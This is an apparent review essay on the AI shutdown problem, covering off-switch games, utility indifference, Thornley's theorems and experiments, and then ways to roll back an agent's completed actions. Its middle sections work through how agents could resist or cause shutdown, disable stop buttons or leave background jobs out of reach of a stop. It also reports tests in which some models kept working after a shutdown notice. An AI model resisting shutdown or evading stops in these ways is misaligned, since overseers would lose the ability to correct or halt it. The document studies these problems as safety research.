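*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption that the agent's goal is settled. Its agent tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. When considering an action, the agent can take it without giving her a chance to object, switch itself off, or defer by telling her the action and letting her either allow it or switch the agent off.

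Let *U* be the action's value to the person who can stop the agent, with switching off worth 0. Acting at once is worth the average of *U* over everything the agent considers possible. If the agent defers to her and she always judges correctly, she stops it whenever *U* is negative, which replaces those values with 0. Deferring is therefore never worse on average than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks *U* could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational chooser worse off on average.

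Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the person never errs, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, since she prevents the loss. If she errs with probability *e*, she blocks a good action or allows a bad one that often, and deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This exceeds 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

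| Her error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |

In the last row, her decision is no better than a coin toss. Deferring to her then has the same value as letting a random fault switch the agent off half the time, and the agent does better by acting at once. An agent in this game has a reason to keep the off switch only because her use of it is evidence about *U*.

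The limit of 0.18 depends on how confident the agent is. If it puts the chance of a good result at 0.99 instead of 0.9, deferring is better only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. Once it is certain, acting at once is better if it expects her to make even one mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent certain of her preferences will defer only to someone who never errs.

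The two kinds of error don't matter equally, though, which weakens the result for agents like the one in the workshop. If she wrongly blocks good actions at rate *r* and wrongly allows bad ones at rate *m*, deferring is worth 9(1 − *r*) − 2*m*. A person who allows everything leaves the agent with 7, the same as if it had never asked. The testers in Anthropic's study allowed about 86% of dangerous commands, but an agent with such a supervisor would gain by deferring if she blocked fewer than about 3% of the good actions. In this model, frequent needless stops give the agent a reason to disable its off switch, while inattentive approval gives it little reason to, even though such approval makes the switch nearly useless to the user.

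Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic error model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They also let the agent's belief about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

Δ = σ² × *s* − |μ| × Pr(correction)

where *s* measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value, and a correction is a decision that overrides the agent's best guess. Uncertainty and a responsive person favour deferring. A strong expectation that the action is good, combined with frequent corrections, counts against it. Their example of an agent that should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

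A developer can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then defer on everything and be of little use, like an agent that asks for approval at every step. In simulations, the agent was most valuable to people when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less valuable, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

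The game has only one round, and her decision is the agent's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent could learn about *U* another way, it might do best to disable the switch, get that information, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side information the other lacks. Giving either side more information can then make the agent defer more often or less often, even when both reason perfectly. Better displays for the user and better data for the agent therefore do not necessarily make the agent easier to stop.

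### An agent with the wrong model of its user

The result also requires the agent to interpret the person's behaviour correctly. Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015 with an agent that tries to maximise people's satisfaction but is uncertain what satisfies them. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people by turning it off.

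Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, expressed the objection in numbers. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework that includes the off-switch game.) In the example, a person has one of two equally likely tastes. A risky action is worth 2 to her if she has the first taste and −50 if she has the second, while a safe action is worth 1 either way. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error that causes the agent to calculate the −50 as +54.

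The faulty agent treats her orders as evidence about her taste, but no order can change its choice, because it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both exceed 1. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and she has the second taste, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in the remaining cases, so she loses on average however she gives her orders. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help as long as the agent decides whether to follow it, because it judges the instruction by the same faulty formula.

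If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey the instruction, she can gain on average. She orders the safe action first and shuts the agent down if it tries the risky one. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But Carey adds a version in which the agent can reach the same outcome by a route where the button doesn't work. The faulty agent takes that route, and she again loses on average.

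Carey concluded that a stop should depend on as little of the agent as possible. He wanted a small module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the agent's actions when a shutdown command arrives. The rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the agent's reward function or beliefs are wrong. He thought such a design quite feasible but did not supply one. A stop in the harness can serve as the module. To prevent the agent from removing it, a developer today would mostly rely on keeping the module, the leases and the credentials where none of the agent's tools can change them.

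Carey chose his numbers to make the point, so they don't show how common such errors are. But his objection doesn't depend on them. People most need a shutdown button when something else in the system has gone wrong, and the off-switch result assumes that the agent's model of its user is still correct.

### How interruptions bias learning

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sorts the proposed remedies into three groups. Developers can make the agent uncertain of its goal (as in the off-switch game), make it indifferent to shutdown, or make it act as if shutdown would never happen. The last two are equivalent in a certain sense.

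Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator wanted the boxes outside brought in and shut the robot down only to keep it dry.

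They require that interruptions leave no such bias in the long run. An agent is safely interruptible if, however often the operator has interrupted it, its own choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learning method meets this condition depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both add the reward just received to the estimated value of the next action, reduced by a discount factor because it comes later. They differ in which next action they count:

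- Q-learning counts the best action available in the new situation, whatever the agent does next.
- Sarsa counts the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the robot steps outside in the rain and the operator forces it back in. Carrying a box has an estimated value of 1, going back in has 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning still moves its estimate for stepping outside towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 0.9 × 0 = 0 because the robot went back in, and over many wet and dry days its estimate for going outside becomes too low. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change called Safe-Sarsa, in which the update after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

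In a second toy problem, an agent that takes interruptions into account avoids them. It can choose a task with a reward of 1 per step, which the operator may interrupt, or one with a reward of 0.9 per step, which is never interrupted. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, the first task is worth 2 in total and the second 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first task is worth less than 1.75, so the agent chooses the second.

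This works only if the learning method receives the interruption as a change in the agent's own action. If the robot's data showed that it had carried a box and earned nothing, Q-learning would also learn the wrong value.

The result holds only under narrow conditions. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. Since constant interruptions could prevent it from trying everything, the agent must sometimes ignore the button, though less and less often. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the chance of ignoring a press at step *t* is *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, an agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller constant lowers the figure, but the agent would still ignore some presses during training,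 which an operator who needs every press to work wouldn't accept.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is right. They leave open whether developers can easily make policy-search methods safe in this sense, and the usual methods for training language models with rewards are policy-search methods. The result does not cover scheduled stops, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should leave its work in a safe state before a scheduled stop, but an agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come has no reason to do so.

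In most products, the workshop agent's model doesn't learn during a run, so a single stop can't bias it. Bias could arise if the developer later trained a model on recorded runs and scored each stopped run as a failure. Training would then penalize whatever the agent had been doing, even if the user stopped it because she changed her mind, and the model might learn to avoid situations in which users press stop.

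### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues asked for more than an agent that tolerates interruption. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, repairs safety measures that break (or at least reports the breakage), and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents. To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they considered only a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, that meets five conditions:

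1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when its stop button is pressed, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent, and the chance of a press is one half. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. An agent that can prevent a press by giving up 1 unit of the task's value gets 9, so it prevents the press. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 on average, and an agent that can make somebody press it gets 20. Soares and colleagues note that such an agent might behave badly on purpose to get itself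 shut down. Both incentives disappear if shutting down is worth exactly 10, but one of them returns if the value the agent expects from continuing its task changes.

Utility indifference keeps the two values equal by recalculating the payment. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with an AI whose makers keep a finger on a detonator, and asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action *a*, somebody presses the button or doesn't, and the agent then acts once more. If nobody presses it, the agent receives its normal utility, *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it receives a shutdown utility, *U*ₛ, plus a correction:

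*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ if nobody presses, given *a*] − E[*U*ₛ if somebody presses, given *a*]

E is the expected value. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected from continuing, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any of its normal utility to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the correction is fixed by then and only *U*ₛ is left to maximise.

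Condition 4 fails, however. Suppose the workshop agent hands the emails to a background job, and registering the job with the harness so that a stop reaches it would take an extra second. Leaving the job unregistered makes shutdown score much lower on *U*ₛ, but the correction rises by exactly the same amount and cancels the loss, so the agent skips registration to save the second. According to Soares and colleagues, such an agent would not accept even the smallest loss to keep its shutdown behaviour intact.

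Conditions 2 and 3 also fail, though less obviously. Before the button is pressed, the agent maximises its normal utility on the assumption that nobody will press it. Suppose its utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button guarantees heads, so it calculates an expected utility of 10. It builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. By the same reasoning, it would remove any mechanism that shuts it down after good news. Soares and colleagues compare this to managing the news instead of the outcome, and suggest that a different way of handling hypothetical events might fix it. They thought the failure of condition 4 would be harder to fix.

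Carey found a related weakness in a simple version that matches the compensating reward to what the agent expects once it is in reach of the button. The agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if doing so would leave it slightly better off, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts. A safeguard shouldn't depend on such a small difference.

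Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that would gain by deceiving its programmers still has a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. Even a perfect formula would need a definition of shutting down, which they found hard to give for an agent in charge of heavy machinery on a half-finished building.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises these failures. It considers agents that can be switched off and can tamper with their own rewards, and proves that no single reward whose discounted sum the agent maximises meets all five conditions in every such environment. The paper instead keeps several rewards separate and ranks them. The agent uses its task reward only to choose among actions that are equally good by the higher-ranked safety rewards, so no amount of success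 at the task can make up for disabling the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) arrives at a similar ranking, since "non-Archimedean" means that no quantity of one good compensates for the loss of another. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the agent can block or cause shutdown instructions. With a ranking, much of the difficulty lies in defining the safety rewards, because somebody still has to describe tampering and shutdown in terms the agent can't satisfy by accident.

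### Thornley's theorems

Most of these results assume an agent that maximises the expected value of a number. Thornley asks how far the problem of agents resisting being stopped extends beyond such agents. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet certain conditions.

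In the setting of the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely, without changing anything else. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem relies on conditions that sound harmless, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences between two options don't depend on what other options are available, and that it prefers a higher chance of getting an outcome it prefers. The agent must also not care about interfering with the button as such.

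An agent with no preference about the button would avoid the first theorem's conclusion, but the second theorem shows that an agent can rarely lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. A short run and a long run could each produce from 0 to 5 facts, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. Within each length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. If its preferences are complete (they rank every pair of options as better, worse or exactly equal) and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

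The third theorem concerns an agent that has to give something up to influence the button. Suppose it would rather discover 5 facts now and 5 later than 6 now and 3 later, and would rather discover 6 now and 3 later than 6 now followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it prefers 5 now and 5 later to 6 now followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. An agent needs some such patience to be useful, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown.

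A developer could train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would provide real assurance, because interference is a complex concept and nobody can yet confirm that a trained model has learned it in a form that holds in every likely situation.

### An agent without preferences about its lifetime

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 5 would prefer the short run if it offered 4 instead, whereas a POST agent would still have no preference. In a companion paper,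 Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a user will shut an agent down early. The agent will discover 4 facts if she does and 10 if she doesn't. With the effort it takes to discover one fact, it could instead reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 1%.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Ordinary average |
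|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 facts (50%) | 10 facts (50%) | 7.00 |
| Resist | 3 facts (1%) | 9 facts (99%) | 8.94 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists. An agent of Thornley's kind compares 4 with 3 and 10 with 9. Resisting is worse at both lengths, so the agent doesn't interfere with the button. Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to be uncertain about its goal, so the user's mistakes give it no reason to bypass her.

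In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to train this behaviour into reinforcement-learning agents that collect coins on a small grid. Thorstad describes their two measures as neutrality, which is highest when an agent picks each possible length equally often, and usefulness, which is the share of the available coins it collects, given the length it has picked. The agents came close to the maximum on both. This setting is much simpler than that of an agent with access to mail and money, but the result shows that a developer can train the pattern and not just define it.

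Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful. In his example, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and reach more coins. An ordinary agent always extends the run, while a neutral one does so about half the time. If the long run offered 100 coins and the short run 1, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and still get the maximum score for usefulness. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax-dodger who argues that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to prison, and overlooks that paying affects whether he goes to prison. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

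How serious this drawback is depends on how often an agent should extend its own run. For many office tasks, the user or the harness sets the limit, and the agent only has to do good work within it. But suppose the workshop agent's lease is about to expire just after it has cancelled the May hotel. A good assistant would ask for more time, but an agent with no preference about its lifetime has no reason to. The harness would have to renew the lease itself whenever the work is not in a safe state.

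### Disputes about the theorems

Thorstad also questions whether the first theorem describes the case that matters, because it concerns an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating something nasty to leaving it, and still drop it when its owner asks. A request gives the agent evidence that continuing may do harm, and it also means that interfering with the button would be disobeying somebody. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes would then care about interference as such, so the theorem's condition that it doesn't would no longer hold.

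This reply has some force, but its first half relies on the same argument as the off-switch game, so it is open to Carey's objection that a faulty agent can receive a clear request and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Thorstad answers that an emphatic warning of catastrophe would fail only if the agent were badly confused or almost indifferent to people, and that nobody has yet shown that agents will be like this. When the stakes are smaller, a mild misunderstanding might be enough to make a request fail. For example, "Stop, I'm not sure about the hotel" gives an agent only weak evidence that moving the workshop is a bad idea.

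Other formal arguments concern which goals training is likely to produce. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, and assumed that every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. For each function under which the agent would choose shutdown, another swaps the reward of shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future reward, it would avoid shutdown under the second function. When there are many such states, it would avoid shutdown under most of the functions. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because models carry over what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

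*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which the 2023 work builds. Those theorems count how many rearrangements of an agent's values would favour avoiding shutdown. The paper objects that such a count is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. This seems right, but the theorems still show that a developer can't assume a goal is safe merely because it doesn't mention survival.

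### What tests of present models can show

According to Thorstad's review, some leading models kept working in tests after being notified of a shutdown, although clearer instructions sharply reduced this and sometimes eliminated it. Such tests show that an instruction to finish a task can outweigh an instruction to stop.

Shutdown experiments show much less about a model's motive than about its behaviour. A model that carries on may be giving priority to its first instruction, may have misread an ambiguous one, or may be choosing as if staying in operation helped it reach a goal. All three produce the same behaviour when shutdown would leave the task unfinished. Clearer instructions make models more likely to stop, which suggests one of the first two explanations. This doesn't exclude the third, because an agent could have a reason to continue and a stronger reason to obey. Asking the model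 or reading its written reasoning can't settle the question either, since that text may leave out what influenced the choice.

A more informative test would separate shutdown from failure at the task. The tester could tell the model that it will be shut down after the task is finished, or that another agent will complete the work. A model that interferes with shutdown only to finish its task would then have no reason to do so. The tester could also set up the test so that interfering lowers the quality of the work the model was told to do. If a model still interfered repeatedly under clear instructions, across many kinds of task, the evidence for an incentive to avoid shutdown would be much stronger.

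Good behaviour in such tests is also limited evidence. A model that shuts down on request may have had no way to prevent the shutdown, or nothing to gain from preventing it in a short exercise. In either case, under the original argument's assumptions, it would have had no reason to resist.

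## Undoing what the agent did

Stopping the workshop agent doesn't reverse anything it has done. If the user stops it after step 6, she has to decide how much of its work to undo and find out how much she can undo.

### The agent's context and the world

Zhai and colleagues separate the agent's context from the state of the world. The context is the conversation and whatever the model can learn from it. It is stored text, so the harness can always restore an earlier version by deleting everything after a chosen point. The state of the world includes files, bookings and inboxes, and the harness can restore it only as far as the agent's actions allow.

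Restoring only the conversation or only the external state leaves the two inconsistent. If the harness cuts the conversation back to the end of step 4 and changes nothing else, the conversation no longer includes a June hotel booking, so the model will probably make one, even though the hotel already has a booking for 10–11 June. If the user cancels that booking but leaves the conversation alone, the model still has the old confirmation in its context and may never book a replacement.

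Many agents also have a long-term memory, a store of notes that the harness supplies in later sessions. If the agent saved the note "the workshop is on 10–11 June", the wrong date could return a week after the user had corrected everything else. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies the whole memory each time the agent writes to it, so that the user can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier copy. The paper notes that the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit covers a single session and doesn't restore data shared across sessions or anything in outside services. ChronoMem doesn't restore outside services either. Because it restores the whole memory, it would also remove anything unrelated that the agent had learned since that copy was made.

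Research on agents that keep state between sessions rarely includes rollback of any kind. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), only 27 (6%) offered a way to roll back decisions affected by that state, while 269 dealt with retrieving it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the state had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey presents its counts as estimates rather than a census, but its searches targeted rollback and related topics, so they are unlikely to have missed most of the work.

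### Snapshots, inverse actions and compensation

An ordinary undo command either restores a saved copy or runs an inverse operation, and both methods also work for some of an agent's actions. The harness can restore a saved copy, or snapshot, without knowing what the action did, as long as it knows where the effects are. But restoring the snapshot also overwrites every other change made since it was saved.

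An inverse action leaves other changes alone, but it often needs a saved value, such as a calendar entry's original dates. Some inverse actions also stop working after a while. For example, a deleted file can't be restored from a service's recycle bin after the service empties it.

When an action has no exact inverse, the user has to rely on compensation, an idea from databases. A database normally treats a group of changes as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, and it may lock the affected data until the transaction ends. If a transaction takes hours, everyone else who needs the locked data has to wait.

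In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long-running job into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each transaction *T*ᵢ takes effect as soon as it finishes and has a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ. If the job fails after *T*₃, the system runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁ in that order, because later transactions may depend on earlier ones. Other people may already have used the intermediate results, so the compensations leave the system in an acceptable state that may differ from the original one.

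The workshop resembles a saga, but an ordinary saga starts compensating when a transaction fails. All six of the agent's steps succeeded, so somebody has to notice that they were wrong. Zhai and colleagues argue that no improvement in the model can remove the burden of compensation once the agent has acted. Developers can reduce it only by changing the tools or the workflow, such as by adding a way to cancel or moving irreversible steps to the end.

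### How far back to go

Zhai and colleagues then ask how many steps to undo when the user changes her instructions during a run. If the agent has taken *n* steps and the harness keeps the first *k*, the cost is

cost(*k*) = *C*_comp(*k* + 1 … *n*) + *C*_waste(*k* + 1 … *n*)

*C*_comp is the cost of reversing or compensating for the discarded steps, and *C*_waste is the value of the work lost with them. Their earliest-conflict rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and return to the point just before it. They prove that this minimises the cost under three assumptions:

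1. The steps the harness keeps are compatible with the new instructions if and only if all the compensable and irreversible actions among them are.
2. Going back further never lowers the cost of compensation.
3. Going back further never reduces the amount of wasted work.

The proof is short. The first assumption rules out keeping the conflicting action, and the other two imply that the optimal remaining choice is the one that keeps the most steps.

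The Revision Absorber is a program that goes through the compensable and irreversible actions in order and uses a language model to check whether each still fits. When it finds one that doesn't, it reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it. It then cuts the context back to the same point and has the agent plan the rest. If it meets an irreversible action, it can only apply a partial remedy.

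Suppose the workshop user writes "the dates are 17–18 June" after step 6. Step 4, cancelling the May hotel, still fits because the workshop is no longer in May. Step 5, booking a hotel for 10–11 June, is the first compensable action that conflicts with the new dates, so the run returns to the end of step 4. A full restart would instead undo everything and begin again.

| | Return to the end of step 4 | Full restart |
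|---|---|---|
| Cancel the hotel for 10–11 June | $150 | $150 |
| Correct the email | One message to 40 guests | One message to 40 guests |
| Rebook the May hotel, then cancel it again | Not needed | At least $200 |
| Agenda and calendar | Still show 10–11 June | Back to May |
| Steps discarded | 2 | 6 |

The restart is meant to recreate the starting state, so it rebooks a hotel nobody wants. The new run then cancels that hotel at step 4, which costs another $200, or more if the second booking has worse terms.

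### Where the rule fails the workshop

The rule leaves the wrong date in the agenda and the calendar. Steps 2 and 3 wrote it there before the rollback point, and the program never checks those steps because they are reversible. The first assumption is therefore false here. Zhai and colleagues defend it as a reasonable approximation when reversible actions don't limit what the agent can do next. Steps 2 and 3 meet that condition because the agent can easily change both dates, but it has to realise that it should.

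The new plan must therefore begin by repairing steps 2 and 3. It is cheaper to keep the later steps and replace the wrong dates with 17–18 June than to treat steps 2 and 3 as conflicts and go back to step 1. Going back would make the program compensate for step 4 as well, which would cost $200 needlessly. If the harness stores the date as one field of an accepted plan, it can find every completed step that used the field and list those steps for repair.

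The rule also undoes harmless actions that come after the conflict. Suppose the agent had booked the June hotel before cancelling the May one, so that the workshop was never without a hotel. The June booking would still be the earliest conflict, but the cancellation would come after it. The program would rebook the May hotel, and the new plan would cancel it again. The safer order of steps therefore makes this kind of rollback take more work. A repair that left harmless steps in place might take less work, but the proof compares only single cut-off points.

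In the published pseudocode, the program also compensates for the discarded actions from the earliest to the latest, which is the reverse of the order a saga uses. The order matters little for the hotel and the email. But if the agent had created a folder and then edited a file in it, removing the folder first would delete the file before the edit could be reversed.

Zhai and colleagues measure how hard a task is to revise by its reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that are read-only or reversible. With one tool for each of its six steps, the workshop has a ratio of 3/6, or 0.5. They claim that in a run of *n* actions, we can expect at least (1 − ratio) × *n* that can't be undone without some loss. This doesn't follow, because the ratio counts tools and not how often the agent uses them. If the agent read the 40 guests' calendars one at a time and then carried out steps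 2 to 6, it would take 45 actions. The formula gives at least 22.5 that can't be undone without loss, but there are only three.

### Results on StreamBench

To test the rule, Zhai and colleagues built StreamBench, which has simulated tools and three tasks: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. In each run, immediately after the agent took its first compensable or irreversible action, it received changed instructions that contradicted that action. A separate language model then scored the result from 1 to 5.

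| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps wasted | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Tell the agent but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The rule's results were close in quality to those of a full restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. An agent that had the new instructions from the start scored 3.79, so neither method fully recovered from the late change. The rule used 17% more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than restarting did, but it undid less finished work, which matters most when undoing work costs money or disturbs other people.

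The timing of the change favours the rule, because there was usually just one action to undo. Real users often notice an error later. In further runs with a simulated model, the rule's waste grew to about two steps when the change arrived after all the compensable and irreversible actions, compared with nearly eight for a restart. All the methods had almost the same quality scores at that point.

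The evidence on quality is weaker. When the results are split by reversibility ratio, the rule scores higher than undoing nothing at only one of the four levels, and the averages in this breakdown don't match the overall averages. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rule scored 2.07, a full restart 2.48, and ignoring the change 2.08. Rolling back helps only if the agent can then replan well from the middle of a task.

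### Rewinding files and context together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested rollback on real files. Their system saves a checkpoint each time the harness is about to call the model. The checkpoint pairs the conversation at that moment with a copy of the workspace, the folder in which the agent works. A rewind goes as follows:

1. The agent requests a list of checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
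2. It chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong.
3. The harness ends the run and starts a new process.
4. It restores the files and the conversation to the chosen checkpoint, using the recorded results of earlier actions instead of running them again.
5. It adds the note to the conversation and calls the model.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. After each submission, a program reported the first requirement the agent had failed. Five consecutive failures on the same requirement ended the run. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 87.8% of tasks using AgentRewind, 78.0% when it restarted from scratch with notes from earlier attempts, and 62.2% when it continued without rewinding or restarting. A version in which a second model reviewed every action and blocked unsafe ones completed 34.1%.

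One task shows why rewinding can do better than the alternatives. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite those six. The agent that carried on made new malformed files that didn't match the originals. The agent that restarted recovered the originals each time but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, changed the setting and met every requirement.

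Restoring the files was essential. When the researchers restored only the conversation, success fell to 43.9%, well below the agent's rate when it never rewound. The model was then working from a record that no longer matched the files. When they restored only the files, success was 65.9%, and without the note it was 51.2%.

These gains probably overstate what users should expect, because the researchers built their benchmark around jobs in which later requirements depend on earlier ones and ordinary operations can destroy data. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for carrying on. The agents in the main test also had a program that detected their errors, while the workshop agent has only its user to do that.

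AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. It could restore the workshop agenda if that were a local file, but not the hotel bookings or the email.

The note may contain facts from the abandoned attempt that the rollback has made false. The method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of past attempts and the reason for the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, and any observation that depended on an undone action has to be checked again. After a rollback in the workshop example, the note should still include "the user wants 17–18 June". "A June hotel is booked" should be removed if somebody has cancelled the booking. The note should also keep "the guests have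 an email with the wrong dates", because a rollback can't unsend the email.

Yu and colleagues return to the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure. Like the earliest-conflict rule, their method aims to keep as many sound steps as possible, but the two differ in what they count as a fault. In the workshop example, their method should go back to the end of step 1, because the wrong date enters at step 2. This is the better choice if the harness can restore everything for free, but it is more expensive if a hotel charges $200.

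### Actions that happen twice

A rollback can also repeat actions the agent has already taken. If a harness rebuilds an earlier state by running the recorded actions again, a replayed booking request may create a second booking. AgentRewind avoids this for the steps it keeps by reusing their recorded results.

The steps after the checkpoint pose a different problem because the agent plans them afresh. If the harness has deleted steps 5 and 6 from the conversation and nobody has cancelled the June hotel, the agent will book another for 17–18 June, leaving the user with two bookings. It may also email the guests the new dates as a first announcement instead of a correction, because its context has no record of the earlier email, and some guests will then wonder which email is right.

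Many payment and booking services protect against accidental repeats with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request. If a request arrives twice with the same key, the service returns the first result and does nothing more. This works well when a connection fails and the harness resends an identical request. It is less reliable after a rollback, because the model writes a new request and the harness may give it a new key. Reusing the old key would also be wrong, because the user wants a new booking for different dates.

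The harness therefore needs a record of outside actions that rollback doesn't erase. For each action, the record should show what the agent did, what the service replied and whether anyone has since reversed it. After restoring the conversation, the harness adds to it the actions still in effect, such as "hotel booked for 10–11 June, not cancelled" and "email with these dates sent to 40 guests". It can also hold any new request that looks like a repeat of an earlier action until the user has seen both. Waghmare and Sufi mention one such system, ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent may retry after a rollback.

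### When somebody else has edited the file

Other people may also have worked on the same files since the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent writes the wrong dates, 10–11 June, into the shared agenda, and an hour later a colleague adds a lunchtime talk. Restoring the version from before step 2 would remove the talk along with the wrong dates.

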